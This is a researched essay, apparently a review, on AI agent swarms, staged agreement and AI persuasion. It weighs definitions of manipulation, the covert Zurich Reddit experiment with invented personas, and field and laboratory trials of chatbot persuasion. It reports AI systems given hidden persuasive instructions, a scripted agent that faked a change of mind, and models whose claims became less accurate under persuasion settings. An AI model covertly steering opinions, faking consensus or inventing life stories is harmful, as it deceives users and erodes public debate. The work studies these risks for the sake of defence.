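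So a few strangers can shift opinion a little, at least for a few minutes, but it is less clear that they did so by appearing to be a majority. Donati and Song paid people for accurate guesses about how many other participants held a conservative view on racial inequality. Opposing comments made Democrats think that progressive views were less common, but the change among Republicans was smaller and not significant, and independents' guesses did not change. Yet donations fell among Republicans as well as Democrats, so people may have responded to what the comments said, or come to doubt the organisation, without revising their idea of what most people think.

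The effect on a whole population would also depend on how many people read the comments. Donati and Song ran the same kind of posts as Facebook advertisements that reached about a million users, who had to expand a post before they could see which side the comments took. Only about 3 in 1,000 did. If each of them moved by the full 0.12 standard deviations, the average shift across everyone reached would be

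0.003 × 0.12 ≈ 0.0004 standard deviations,

which is far too small for any survey to detect. This is a rough figure for one advertisement. Comments are easier to see on other platforms, and a swarm could return to the same people every day. Whether many small exposures add up or wear off is the question on which the argument depends, and Donati and Song measured attitudes only once, straight after the posts.

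Their figures also suggest a limit on how quickly a swarm could improve its own messages by testing them. Only 0.23% of users who saw the posts without comments clicked the link, and opposing comments raised that rate by about 15%. A tester would need about 330,000 people for each version of a message to detect a difference of that size reliably. A million such tests would require more than 600 billion views. A swarm could learn faster from conversations, which carry more information than clicks, or accept less certainty.

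Engagement figures can also mislead an operator. On Facebook, the opposing comments raised reactions, comments and shares by 43%, and most of the extra activity supported the original post. An operator trying to damage Color of Change might have concluded that the comments had backfired, although similar comments reduced donations in the survey. The students' bot contest had a similar problem, because its scoring rewarded engagement and most teams chose volume over careful persuasion.

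Swarms may find it easier to break up agreement than to create it. In the shape-describing experiment, groups settled on a shared description over 40 rounds. When one participant in eight was an agent, people's descriptions prevailed. The final descriptions were 23% less alike than in all-human groups when a third of participants were agents, and 15% less alike when half were. The agents' descriptions took over only when agents made up three-quarters of the group. Describing a shape is very different from debating politics, but the pattern fits the Facebook posts, where disagreement had an effect and added support had almost none.

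Schroeder and colleagues were more open about this weakness in the preprint, where they wrote that field experiments "still find modest, if any, attitude shifts". The *Science* article omits that sentence. In both versions, they acknowledge that a Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, which they attribute partly to the limits of human labour. Yet some of the routes would survive even if faked agreement never changed anyone's mind, because harassment only has to frighten its target and suspicion alone can make people withdraw.

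### Trends that could limit the harm

Schroeder and colleagues concede that several trends work against this danger. People are becoming more sceptical of unverified content, some are moving to smaller communities, and interest is returning to news outlets that answer for their mistakes. Platforms also have a reason to act, because they lose revenue when users leave, but Schroeder and colleagues expect them to keep fake activity at a tolerable level instead of removing it. The researchers doubt that well-meant swarms could counteract hostile ones, and prefer remedies such as detecting coordinated accounts and making manipulation less profitable.

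These trends are hard to weigh because some of them could both help and harm public debate. A reader who stops reading strangers' posts and returns to an established newspaper is harder for a swarm to reach. But Schroeder and colleagues also count a shift of attention towards celebrities, elites and major brands as a harm, because ordinary people would lose their audience. They say the balance depends on how open and varied the trusted outlets are. That is reasonable, but it makes the prediction hard to test, because the result could count as damage whether people keep trusting social media or leave it.

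Experience does not automatically make people sceptical either. Vassar and colleagues surveyed students before and after the contest and found no significant change in their worry about bots or their confidence in spotting them. Only 83 students answered the second survey, and many had been worried from the start.

Swarms also cannot directly reach people who are offline. According to figures that Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite, 36% of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, against 74% worldwide, and radio was the most common source of news in the 38 African countries surveyed. This offers only limited protection, because those who are online include the journalists, officials and politicians who set the national agenda. When a radio host repeats an opinion from social media, listeners cannot see which accounts it came from.

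## The objection that staged agreement is manipulation even for a good end

Suppose a group of agents persuaded thousands of smokers to quit and did no damage to public debate. Some people would still say the operator had manipulated the smokers, even though quitting made them healthier. The smokers would have responded to agreement that the operator wrote in advance, perhaps believing that several advisers had each considered the matter.

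Whether the objection is right depends on what manipulation is. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They disagree about what else defines it. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) includes peer pressure, guilt trips and exaggeration among its everyday examples. Peer pressure is the example closest to what groups of agents do, and one of the hardest for a definition to cover.

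### What counts as manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. People can weigh an attempt to influence them, and choose whether to resist it, only if they know about it. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness in how people decide, for instance by mentioning what someone's friends believe in the hope that the person will believe it too. But Susser and colleagues treat only hiddenness as strictly necessary. In their view, open pressure may be coercive, or may give someone a bad reason to act, but it isn't manipulation.

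Susser and colleagues give an example of influence for a person's own good. Someone plans to spend the evening drinking martinis and admits that this is a bad idea. Friends who know that the person worries about their weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person is likely to see them. The person stays sober and would agree that this was the better choice. Susser and colleagues still call it manipulation, because the friends secretly influenced the decision.

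The philosopher Robert Noggle looks instead at what the influence does to a person's state of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, for example that beliefs should be true and emotions should suit the situation. This definition covers lies and unearned guilt, but it has trouble with peer pressure, which need not make anyone believe anything false. His 2025 theory therefore defines manipulation as influence that works by causing a mistake. One such mistake is giving in to pressure against your better judgement, though critics doubt that pressure always works that way.

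The legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats manipulation as a matter of degree. Susser and colleagues quote his definition from *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), in which an influence is manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection. Sunstein doesn't require the influence to be hidden, because he thinks it is too hard to say what an influencer would have to reveal. For example, it is unclear whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that people can already guess roughly why the warnings are there, but that the influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for them to turn smokers into drinkers. They also point out that applying the word "sufficiently" requires a value judgement about how much reflection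 people owe one another.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), adapts these ideas to AI. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's ability to reason. The researchers argue that manipulation always causes "process harm", because it fails to respect the person's ability to make up their own mind, but causes "outcome harm" only if it succeeds and the change is bad for the person. They measure the process by counting replies that contain any of eight manipulative cues, including pressure to conform.

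In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) counts an AI system's statement as manipulative if it leads people away from choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly, with the relevant information and enough time to think. Tarsney intends this standard to be stricter than the one people apply to each other, and it doesn't require proof of what the system intended. But because it judges statements by where they lead, it could be more lenient than the other definitions towards staged agreement that leads people to sensible choices.

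### The definitions applied to three arrangements

The table applies each definition to an open group, a persuadee agent and covert accounts. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions, not judgments by the people who proposed those definitions.

| Is it manipulation? | Open group with one view | Persuadee agent with a scripted change of mind | Covert accounts with invented lives |
|---|---|---|---|
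| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Only if users don't realise that the operator fixed the agents' views | Yes | Yes |
| Induced mistake (Noggle) | Yes, if users take the agreement as evidence or give in against their own judgement | Yes | Yes |
| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Partly | Partly, but more than the open group | Largely |
| Process harm (Akbulut and colleagues) | Yes, if the agents press users to conform | Yes | Yes |
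| Unendorsed result (Tarsney) | Depends on the conclusion | Probably not, if the advice is good | Depends on the conclusion |

The definitions disagree most about the open group. Users who discuss self-driving cars with Bella, Cody and Nathan know that all three are AI. Susser and colleagues don't expect people to understand every detail of an influence, as long as their ordinary assumptions about it are reliable. Users understand well enough what is happening if they see the agents as one program with three faces, but not if they think each agent formed its own opinion. The different names and faces encourage that second belief.

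A notice saying that one operator scripted all three agents would correct the impression that they agreed independently. That might satisfy Susser and colleagues, but on Noggle's theory part of the problem would remain. Someone can know that the agreement is worthless as evidence and still give in, against their better judgement, because they feel like an outsider.

The designer's knowledge matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Claudia Mills, who describes a manipulator as someone who knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Song and colleagues write that the number of agents presenting an opinion is unrelated to its accuracy. A designer who knows this and still relies on the number to impress users fits Mills's description, but one who uses several agents only to make the arguments easier to follow does not.

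In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) argues that exploiting people's tendency to follow the crowd can be manipulative without being deceptive. One of his examples is Jim Jones's People's Temple, where the crowd was real. A group of AI agents that poses as a real crowd exploits the same tendency and also deceives people.

Akbulut and colleagues' method could miss some of this pressure, because they measured conversations with one model and classified its replies one at a time. A line such as "we all agree" would probably count as pressure to conform, but three polite replies that each give one opinion might not count, even though the pressure comes from hearing all three.

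Most of the definitions would count the use of the persuadee agent as manipulation, because Yuu's script was hidden. Participants had reason to believe that Yuu had listened and changed its mind, which was false. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, this is manipulation even though the advice about meals was good, as the martini example shows. The case is weaker under Sunstein's definition, because the persuader's arguments still gave people something to think about, and Yuu's early doubts may even have made them think harder.

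Tarsney's test gives a mixed result. Most people would probably endorse eating regular meals after thinking it over, so Yuu didn't lead them to a view about meals that they would reject. But it did mislead them about whether it had been persuaded. The philosopher Anne Barnhill's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, might excuse Yuu as well. Like Noggle, she looks for faulty beliefs, desires and emotions, but she counts only faults that are typically or probably against the person's interest.

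Covert accounts with invented lives come closest to being condemned by every test of manipulation. They hide the speaker, the operator and the purpose, and they support their arguments with experiences that nobody had. Only Tarsney's test could clear such an account, if its arguments led people to conclusions they would endorse, but the invented life would still count as deception.

All of these definitions fit agreement that a person scripted, but some are hard to apply when nobody scripted it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that definitions based on trickery rely on the manipulator's intentions, which AI systems are generally thought to lack. If an operator told a group of agents only to increase donations, the agents might arrive at a show of unanimity that nobody had planned. The operator could still be responsible for not checking what the agents did.

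### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

The most controversial real case took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written replies there from November 2024 to March 2025 without telling users. It mentions dozens of accounts, whereas heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports that the researchers said they had created 13. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments in the forum, which had 3.8 million members, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

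Many of the replies relied on the speaker's supposed identity. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the personas. Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on Reddit* adds that the survivor persona was a man who played down his trauma, and that a separate bot scanned users' profiles to tailor replies to them.

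In a draft paper, the researchers claimed that their AI replies were between three and six times as persuasive as human ones. They counted "deltas", which users award publicly to replies that have changed their view. A delta shows what someone was willing to say at the time, and the researchers didn't check later whether the change lasted. The press reports don't describe the accounts supporting each other in the same discussion, so the experiment is better evidence about the use of invented personal histories than about synthetic consensus.

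The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only afterwards. The moderators told users in April 2025 and called the experiment "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, said it had harmed the forum because members could no longer be sure they were arguing with people.

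The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university replied that it had formally warned the lead researcher, but that the risks were minimal and suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. Reddit's chief legal officer then called the project an "improper and highly unethical experiment" (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). The university later said that the results would stay unpublished and that it was investigating how the researchers had conducted the experiment (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

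The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but defended the experiment. They told the moderators that the subject was so important to society that such a study was crucial "even if it meant disobeying the rules". They said that telling users about the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless, and that they had replied only to people who had asked for opposing arguments.

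The importance of the subject is a serious argument for the experiment, because governments and platforms need to know how persuasive covert AI accounts are, and a laboratory can't fully reproduce a forum where people argue about things they care about. But the benefit would justify the deception only if the researchers had no acceptable way to get similar evidence, and they never asked the moderators for one. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers, especially those who approached it first. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on unsuspecting users. That method would have given the Zurich team less realistic evidence. Asking permission might have prevented the live experiment altogether, but the risk of refusal is hardly a reason not to ask.

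Checking each comment for harmful content was also an inadequate safeguard. A mild, sensible comment from a supposed rape survivor is still false testimony about rape, and no reviewer can judge the loss of trust in a forum by reading one comment at a time. The users who asked for arguments had done so in a forum whose rules excluded AI-generated ones.

One reader of Retraction Watch objected that the words had their effect whoever wrote them, and that everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym anyway. Who wrote an argument doesn't matter if readers can check it for themselves, but "this happened to me" gives them a reason to believe something only if it happened to the writer.

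Critics can object to the Zurich experiment without settling what manipulation is. The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right. The Zurich team used people as experimental subjects without their consent, which most research ethics rules forbid unless there is special justification. Supporters of staged agreement in health programmes can therefore condemn the experiment and still defend their own plans, because their users could sign up, would be the ones to benefit, and need not hear any invented life stories.

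### The user's interest and the user's consent

The simplest defence of staged agreement is that it benefits the user. Few philosophers think this fully answers the objection, because few think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and whose friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The manipulation seems justified overall, but it would have been better if the friend had found an honest way to help her. On this view, manipulation always counts against an act, though other considerations can outweigh it.

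Supporters of staged agreement would therefore need to show that honest methods don't work as well, and so far the evidence is against them. Costello and colleagues' conversations about conspiracy theories were nearly as effective when people were warned that the AI would try to change their minds. Sasaki and Inaba could not show that Yuu's scripted conversion worked better than the persuader alone.

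Akbulut and colleagues' results are more mixed. They gave a model a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance and health, and told it either to use manipulative cues or not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained such cues when it was told to use them and 8.8% when it was told not to deceive, yet people's beliefs changed about equally often. In the health conversations, which concerned invented food supplements, the model reversed more people's preferences when it was told to manipulate. So manipulation may sometimes help an operator. But the study tested persuasion techniques in general, used by one agent, and didn't measure whether anyone's health improved.

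Appealing to the user's interest also lets the operator decide what that interest is. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) gives the example of an AI system that persuades people to count calories. One person reaches a healthy weight, while another, already underweight, loses more. A group of agents that makes disagreement uncomfortable could discourage the second person from saying the advice doesn't suit them.

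The philosopher Massimo Renzo rejects what looks like a better defence, that someone who joins a programme to stop smoking has consented to the goal, so the agents are only helping them to reach it. If I manipulate you to help you get what you want, he writes, I am "still imposing my end on you", because you are no longer free to choose whether and how to pursue your own goal. A patient who wants to lose weight hasn't agreed to let the doctor lie about their blood tests, however much the lie would motivate them.

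People's goals also change. A person might join a programme to give up alcohol and decide after a month that they only want to drink less. A good coach would discuss this with them. Agents scripted to treat every doubt as resistance would hold the user to a goal that is no longer theirs.

Consent to the goal therefore doesn't cover the means, but a person could consent to the means separately. They wouldn't need to know every detail in advance. Patients in drug trials agree that they may receive a placebo without learning which pill they have, and theatre audiences know that actors follow a script but are still moved. A health programme could tell people that some of its agents play fellow learners whose progress is fictional. People who then chose to take part would have accepted the staging.

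Consent answers the objection only if people give it freely and can withdraw it. Ethicists commonly hold that manipulation makes consent invalid, so an operator couldn't use a unanimous group of agents to get that consent. A sentence deep in the terms of service wouldn't be enough either, because most users wouldn't understand what was happening.

### Publicity, nudges and support groups

Another defence applies a publicity test, which Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler borrow from the philosopher John Rawls in their book *Nudge*. The test bars a government from adopting a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its own citizens. Supporters of staged agreement could say that they are happy to describe their methods in public, and most researchers who test groups of agents have published theirs in detail.

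Whether staged agreement can be defended openly depends on who has to be told about it, and when. Defending a method in a journal that its targets will never read is fairly easy. A stricter test is whether the operator could tell users about the method during the conversation. The Zurich researchers failed this test, since they said that disclosure would have made their study unfeasible. Yuu's designers also avoided revealing its role. A group of agents that introduced itself as one program with several voices would pass.

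Some secrets are acceptable even though revealing them in advance would defeat their purpose. A reader's comment on Retraction Watch's article describes the ethicist Sissela Bok's argument that a society can't debate each war plan openly, but can agree openly that governments may keep war plans secret. The reader suggests that the Zurich team could similarly have asked the forum whether members would accept undisclosed AI comments at some point for the sake of research. The members might well have said no. Even if a majority had said yes, that wouldn't amount to consent from the members who voted against, or from newcomers who had never heard of the vote.

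Defenders also compare groups of agents with nudges, such as placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. Something has to be at eye level, they say, so it may as well be the fruit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on a crowded underground train who uses the constant bumping between passengers as cover to push a rival for a job out through the closing doors. Some bumping was unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse the deliberate push. The comparison with nudges is weaker still for groups of agents, because a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, while nothing forces a designer to add a second or third agent.

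Social-norm messages are a closer comparison. Minnesota once encouraged people to pay their taxes by telling them that 90% of residents already did. Susser and colleagues think even this may have been manipulative, depending on how the state presented it, because its purpose may have been hidden. But the figure was true, whereas no such fact supports a norm that agents create in a chat.

People can consistently accept human support groups and still object to staged agreement among agents. Both use social pressure, and organisers of human groups may choose the members with the most encouraging stories to speak. But when a former smoker says that the cravings faded after a month, listeners learn something about what can happen to a person who quits, which they can't learn from an agent that has never smoked. Members of a real group can also disagree with the organiser, relapse or change their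 advice after hearing someone's problems, whereas the agents agree because they are scripted to.

The comparison does support some uses of agents. Agents could pass on true accounts from former smokers who had agreed to share them, remind users of their own reasons for quitting, or help them rehearse how to refuse a cigarette at a party. None of this requires an agent to pretend that it has quit. Human groups are also an imperfect standard, because peer pressure is a common example of manipulation and groups can bully their members.

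### When staged agreement could be acceptable

The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is not typically bad, because small manipulations put nervous people at ease and smooth over awkward moments. On his view, a little staged encouragement might need no special justification. Most other philosophers would expect more justification from an operator who tries to change what people believe or do.

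Before and during the conversation, users would have to know that one operator runs all the agents and decided what they would agree on. They would also have to know whether an agent's doubts or changes of mind are scripted. The agents could not claim experiences that nobody had, and their factual claims would have to be true. Users would need to have chosen both the goal and the method, and to be able to disagree, change the goal or leave without the agents pressing harder.

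Staged agreement would also have to achieve something that one honest agent could not, or there would be no reason to accept its risks. Researchers could test this by giving some people a single agent, others a group, and others the same group with a clear explanation of the script. If the explanation removed the group's advantage, that advantage probably depended on a false belief. If the advantage survived, people might be responding to having company, to hearing the arguments in several voices, or to pressure they could feel but not easily resist. Noggle would still object only to the pressure, and people who had knowingly asked for it, as some do when they hire a strict personal trainer, would have little reason to complain. None of the three teams that tested groups of agents on self-driving cars, donations and healthy eating made this comparison.

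Covert accounts in public debate can't meet these conditions, whatever cause they serve. Their readers haven't chosen a goal or agreed to a method, and the accounts depend on readers not knowing who is speaking.

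## The case that everyday persuasion is much weaker than laboratory persuasion

Hopes for groups of AI agents, and most fears about them, assume that AI can change many people's minds. Sceptics accept that it does so in experiments. But experimenters pay people to sit through a conversation designed to persuade them, and hardly anyone sits through one in ordinary life. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that AI's persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI now out-persuades human experts in studies, but sees "no evidence of AI persuasion in the wild".

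The effect of persuasion on a population depends on how many people it reaches and how far it moves each of them, as with the comments under Color of Change's Facebook advertisements. Laboratory trials guarantee that a persuasive conversation takes place and measure its effect. Sceptics think such conversations rarely happen outside the laboratory.

### What the laboratory trials found

Nobody in this dispute seriously contests the laboratory results. Some of the best known come from Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, who had chatbots argue for a candidate before three national elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Czarnek gives the second figure as 2.3 in *AI chatbots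 can sway voters more than traditional political ads* (Science in Poland). More than 2,300 Americans took part. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved a candidate's opponents by about 10 points.

These are large effects for a three-round chat. Political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). They also report that roughly a third of the chatbots' effect remained a month later. David Rand, a senior author of the trials, said that about one in 10 respondents in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, changed how they said they would vote. He also warned that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes", as The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports.

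The chatbots persuaded mainly by offering facts. When the researchers stopped them from using facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. The chatbots rarely used social pressure, so we can learn little from these trials about what a group of agents could add.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive by analysing more than 91,000 conversations between UK adults and 19 models on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Across the conditions tested, they shifted people's views by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Among people who talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

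Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy the researchers tried, including storytelling and moral appeals. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with every feature set for maximum persuasion would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed.

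This reduced accuracy. Under the most persuasive settings, 29.7% of the factual claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under other instructions, but only 62% of the time when the researchers told it to use information. Rand attributes this to the model running out of true facts as it is asked for more and more of them.

The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. An operator could therefore drop some false claims without losing much persuasive power, at least on issues where both sides have true things to say. Costello and colleagues found an exception in conspiracy theories, which have few facts in their favour.

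More recent models are also more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and other persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI did better even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The experts matched the AI only when they had been coached and it had to write at human speed and length.

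That result suggests a problem for anyone who wants to use the same ability on the public. AI wins by quickly supplying a lot of information to someone who keeps reading. The 2025 study had already called this a "critical bottleneck", because people may not stick with demanding political discussions when they have no survey to complete. Rand likewise says that getting people to engage with a chatbot at all is a high bar.

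### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. A company that wanted to influence its users could be much subtler. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the psychologist Jacob Teeny gave the example of someone who asks about dinner and hears that a dish is Kamala Harris's favourite.

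Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this kind of influence. They built their own chatbot service, with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email. People used the service for four weeks so that they would get to know and trust it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks:

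- For 1,422 people, a secret instruction told the chatbot to argue against their existing opinion of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.
- Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI in the final survey, as in a laboratory trial.

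The secret instruction let the chatbot raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the user was already discussing something related, such as jobs or taxes. Otherwise, the researchers gave persuasion a good chance of working. They chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits into many everyday conversations, and they paid people for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

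| Change compared with people who received no persuasion | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to UBI (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Attitude to UBI (points on a five-point scale) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Belief that the chatbot was trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

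One overt conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. The covert effect on attitudes was only just statistically significant. The one-point change in the hypothetical vote could be due to chance, but its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the experiment doesn't rule out a shift large enough to matter to a campaign.

### Why the covert effect was so small

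Many people never received the message. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter universal basic income (UBI), but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had been in at least one conversation that mentioned UBI, and only 44% in one where the chatbot argued its assigned side.

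Low exposure explains only part of the difference, though. Among people who completed the final survey, the secret instruction raised the share who met the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only those people, its average effect on them was about

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

That is twice the effect on the whole group, but only about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. The messages must therefore have been weaker, or their effect must have worn off. They were certainly shorter, since the sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an overt one.

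The timing also favoured the overt conversation. Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately afterwards, whereas people in the covert group might have last heard about UBI weeks before they were surveyed. If the overt effect had faded to about 40% of its initial size, as in the British trial, it would have been roughly 0.14 standard deviations, or twice, rather than five times, the covert effect on the people reached. Nobody knows how much would have lasted, because the researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey when they saw how small the covert effect was.

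Small exposures did not add up in this experiment, contrary to what supporters of the swarm argument could hope. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign of a growing effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for UBI were no more persuaded than the rest, although they received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest openings. But even they received fewer than two on average over eight weeks, and someone who visits a forum every day could see that many from a swarm in one morning.

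An earlier test on the same service suggests that a covert instruction can change attitudes if the subject comes up. Researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either secretly argued for the benefits of social media or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and by about nine weeks after the instructions ended it was no longer detectable.

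Outside experiments, political subjects seldom come up in conversations with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.51% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterms. Only about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. At those rates, a user who has ten conversations a week would, on average, discuss an election about once every 20 weeks and ask how to vote about once every 19 years. Real use is uneven, though, and the people who bring up politics tend to be the most engaged and the hardest to persuade.

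A company could try to overcome this by making its chatbot mention politics more often, but users might notice. Even the restrained instruction made people rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and slightly reduced their willingness to recommend it or keep using it, though their use did not measurably fall during the experiment. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. The company would therefore risk losing users and having less influence over those who stayed.

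### Evidence from accounts on social media

Influence through a crowd of accounts is rather different from influence through a personal assistant. On crowds of accounts, sceptics can point to the 2016 American election, when the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) compared surveys of 1,496 American users before and after the campaign with the posts that had appeared in their feeds.

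Eady and colleagues estimate that the Russian campaign might have reached about 32 million people, but 1% of the users in their sample accounted for 70% of the exposure. People who identified strongly as Republicans saw about nine times as many of the Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, and many of them presumably supported Trump already. Posts from news media and politicians also far outnumbered the Russian ones. In the last month of the election campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, along with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

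Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between seeing the Russian posts and changes in people's opinions, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. This is good evidence against a large effect, but weaker evidence against a small one. For 17 of the 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation, they could rule out relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is about six times the covert effect in the UBI experiment. They also observed which posts people saw instead of assigning them at random, and their estimates depend heavily on the few users who saw most of the posts.

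A newer field experiment used bots on Reddit but measured users' activity, not their opinions. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, gave users small symbolic awards from an account that either looked human or openly called itself a bot. Each award came with a message that praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the user had won a lottery. Including a control group that received no award, the experiment had nine groups and 2,442 cases.

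None of the awards made people post more over the next 12 hours. Users who won a bot's lottery posted less than the control group, and their posts had a less positive tone. This apparent backfire is tentative, because a few such differences would appear by chance among so many comparisons, and Oda and colleagues did not make the statistical correction they had planned. The evidence is clearer that users replied to the human-looking account more often than to the bot, which fits other evidence that people respond less to programs they recognise as AI.

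Sceptics can take this as a sign that crude automated attention has little effect on a busy platform. But it provides little evidence about political persuasion, because Oda and colleagues deliberately avoided political forums and never argued for anything. They warn that users who resist simple tricks may still fall for schemes that simulate human conversation.

### Many voices and close votes

People who fear swarms can accept all of these findings and reply that nobody has yet measured whether a person's opinions change when several seemingly independent AI personas talk to them about politics. Velez and colleagues used one assistant, which everyone knew was AI. The Russian campaign relied on people to run its accounts, and the Reddit bots only handed out awards.

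A group of covert accounts would avoid some of the assistant's difficulties. It could join forums where people already discuss politics instead of waiting for someone to mention taxes. A user who became suspicious of one account might still trust the others. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could catch a biased chatbot by asking it the same questions repeatedly and watching for changes in its answers, but that is hard to do with accounts whose operator is unknown.

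However, these accounts would lose much of what makes laboratory chatbots persuasive. A forum comment is usually more like a passing remark than a nine-minute conversation, and readers can scroll past it. In the British trials, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A swarm would probably reach more people than a covert assistant but affect each of them less than a laboratory chatbot does. Experiments that vary the number of agents are meant to test whether apparent agreement can make up for this shallower contact.

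The other reply is that a small effect can still decide a close vote. Suppose that half of all voters in a referendum use the same assistant, and that it raises the "yes" vote among them by one percentage point. The "yes" vote in the whole electorate then rises by

0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points,

and the "no" vote falls by the same amount, so the margin changes by a full point. Some votes are closer than that. Velez and colleagues themselves say that effects of the size they found could matter in a close election.

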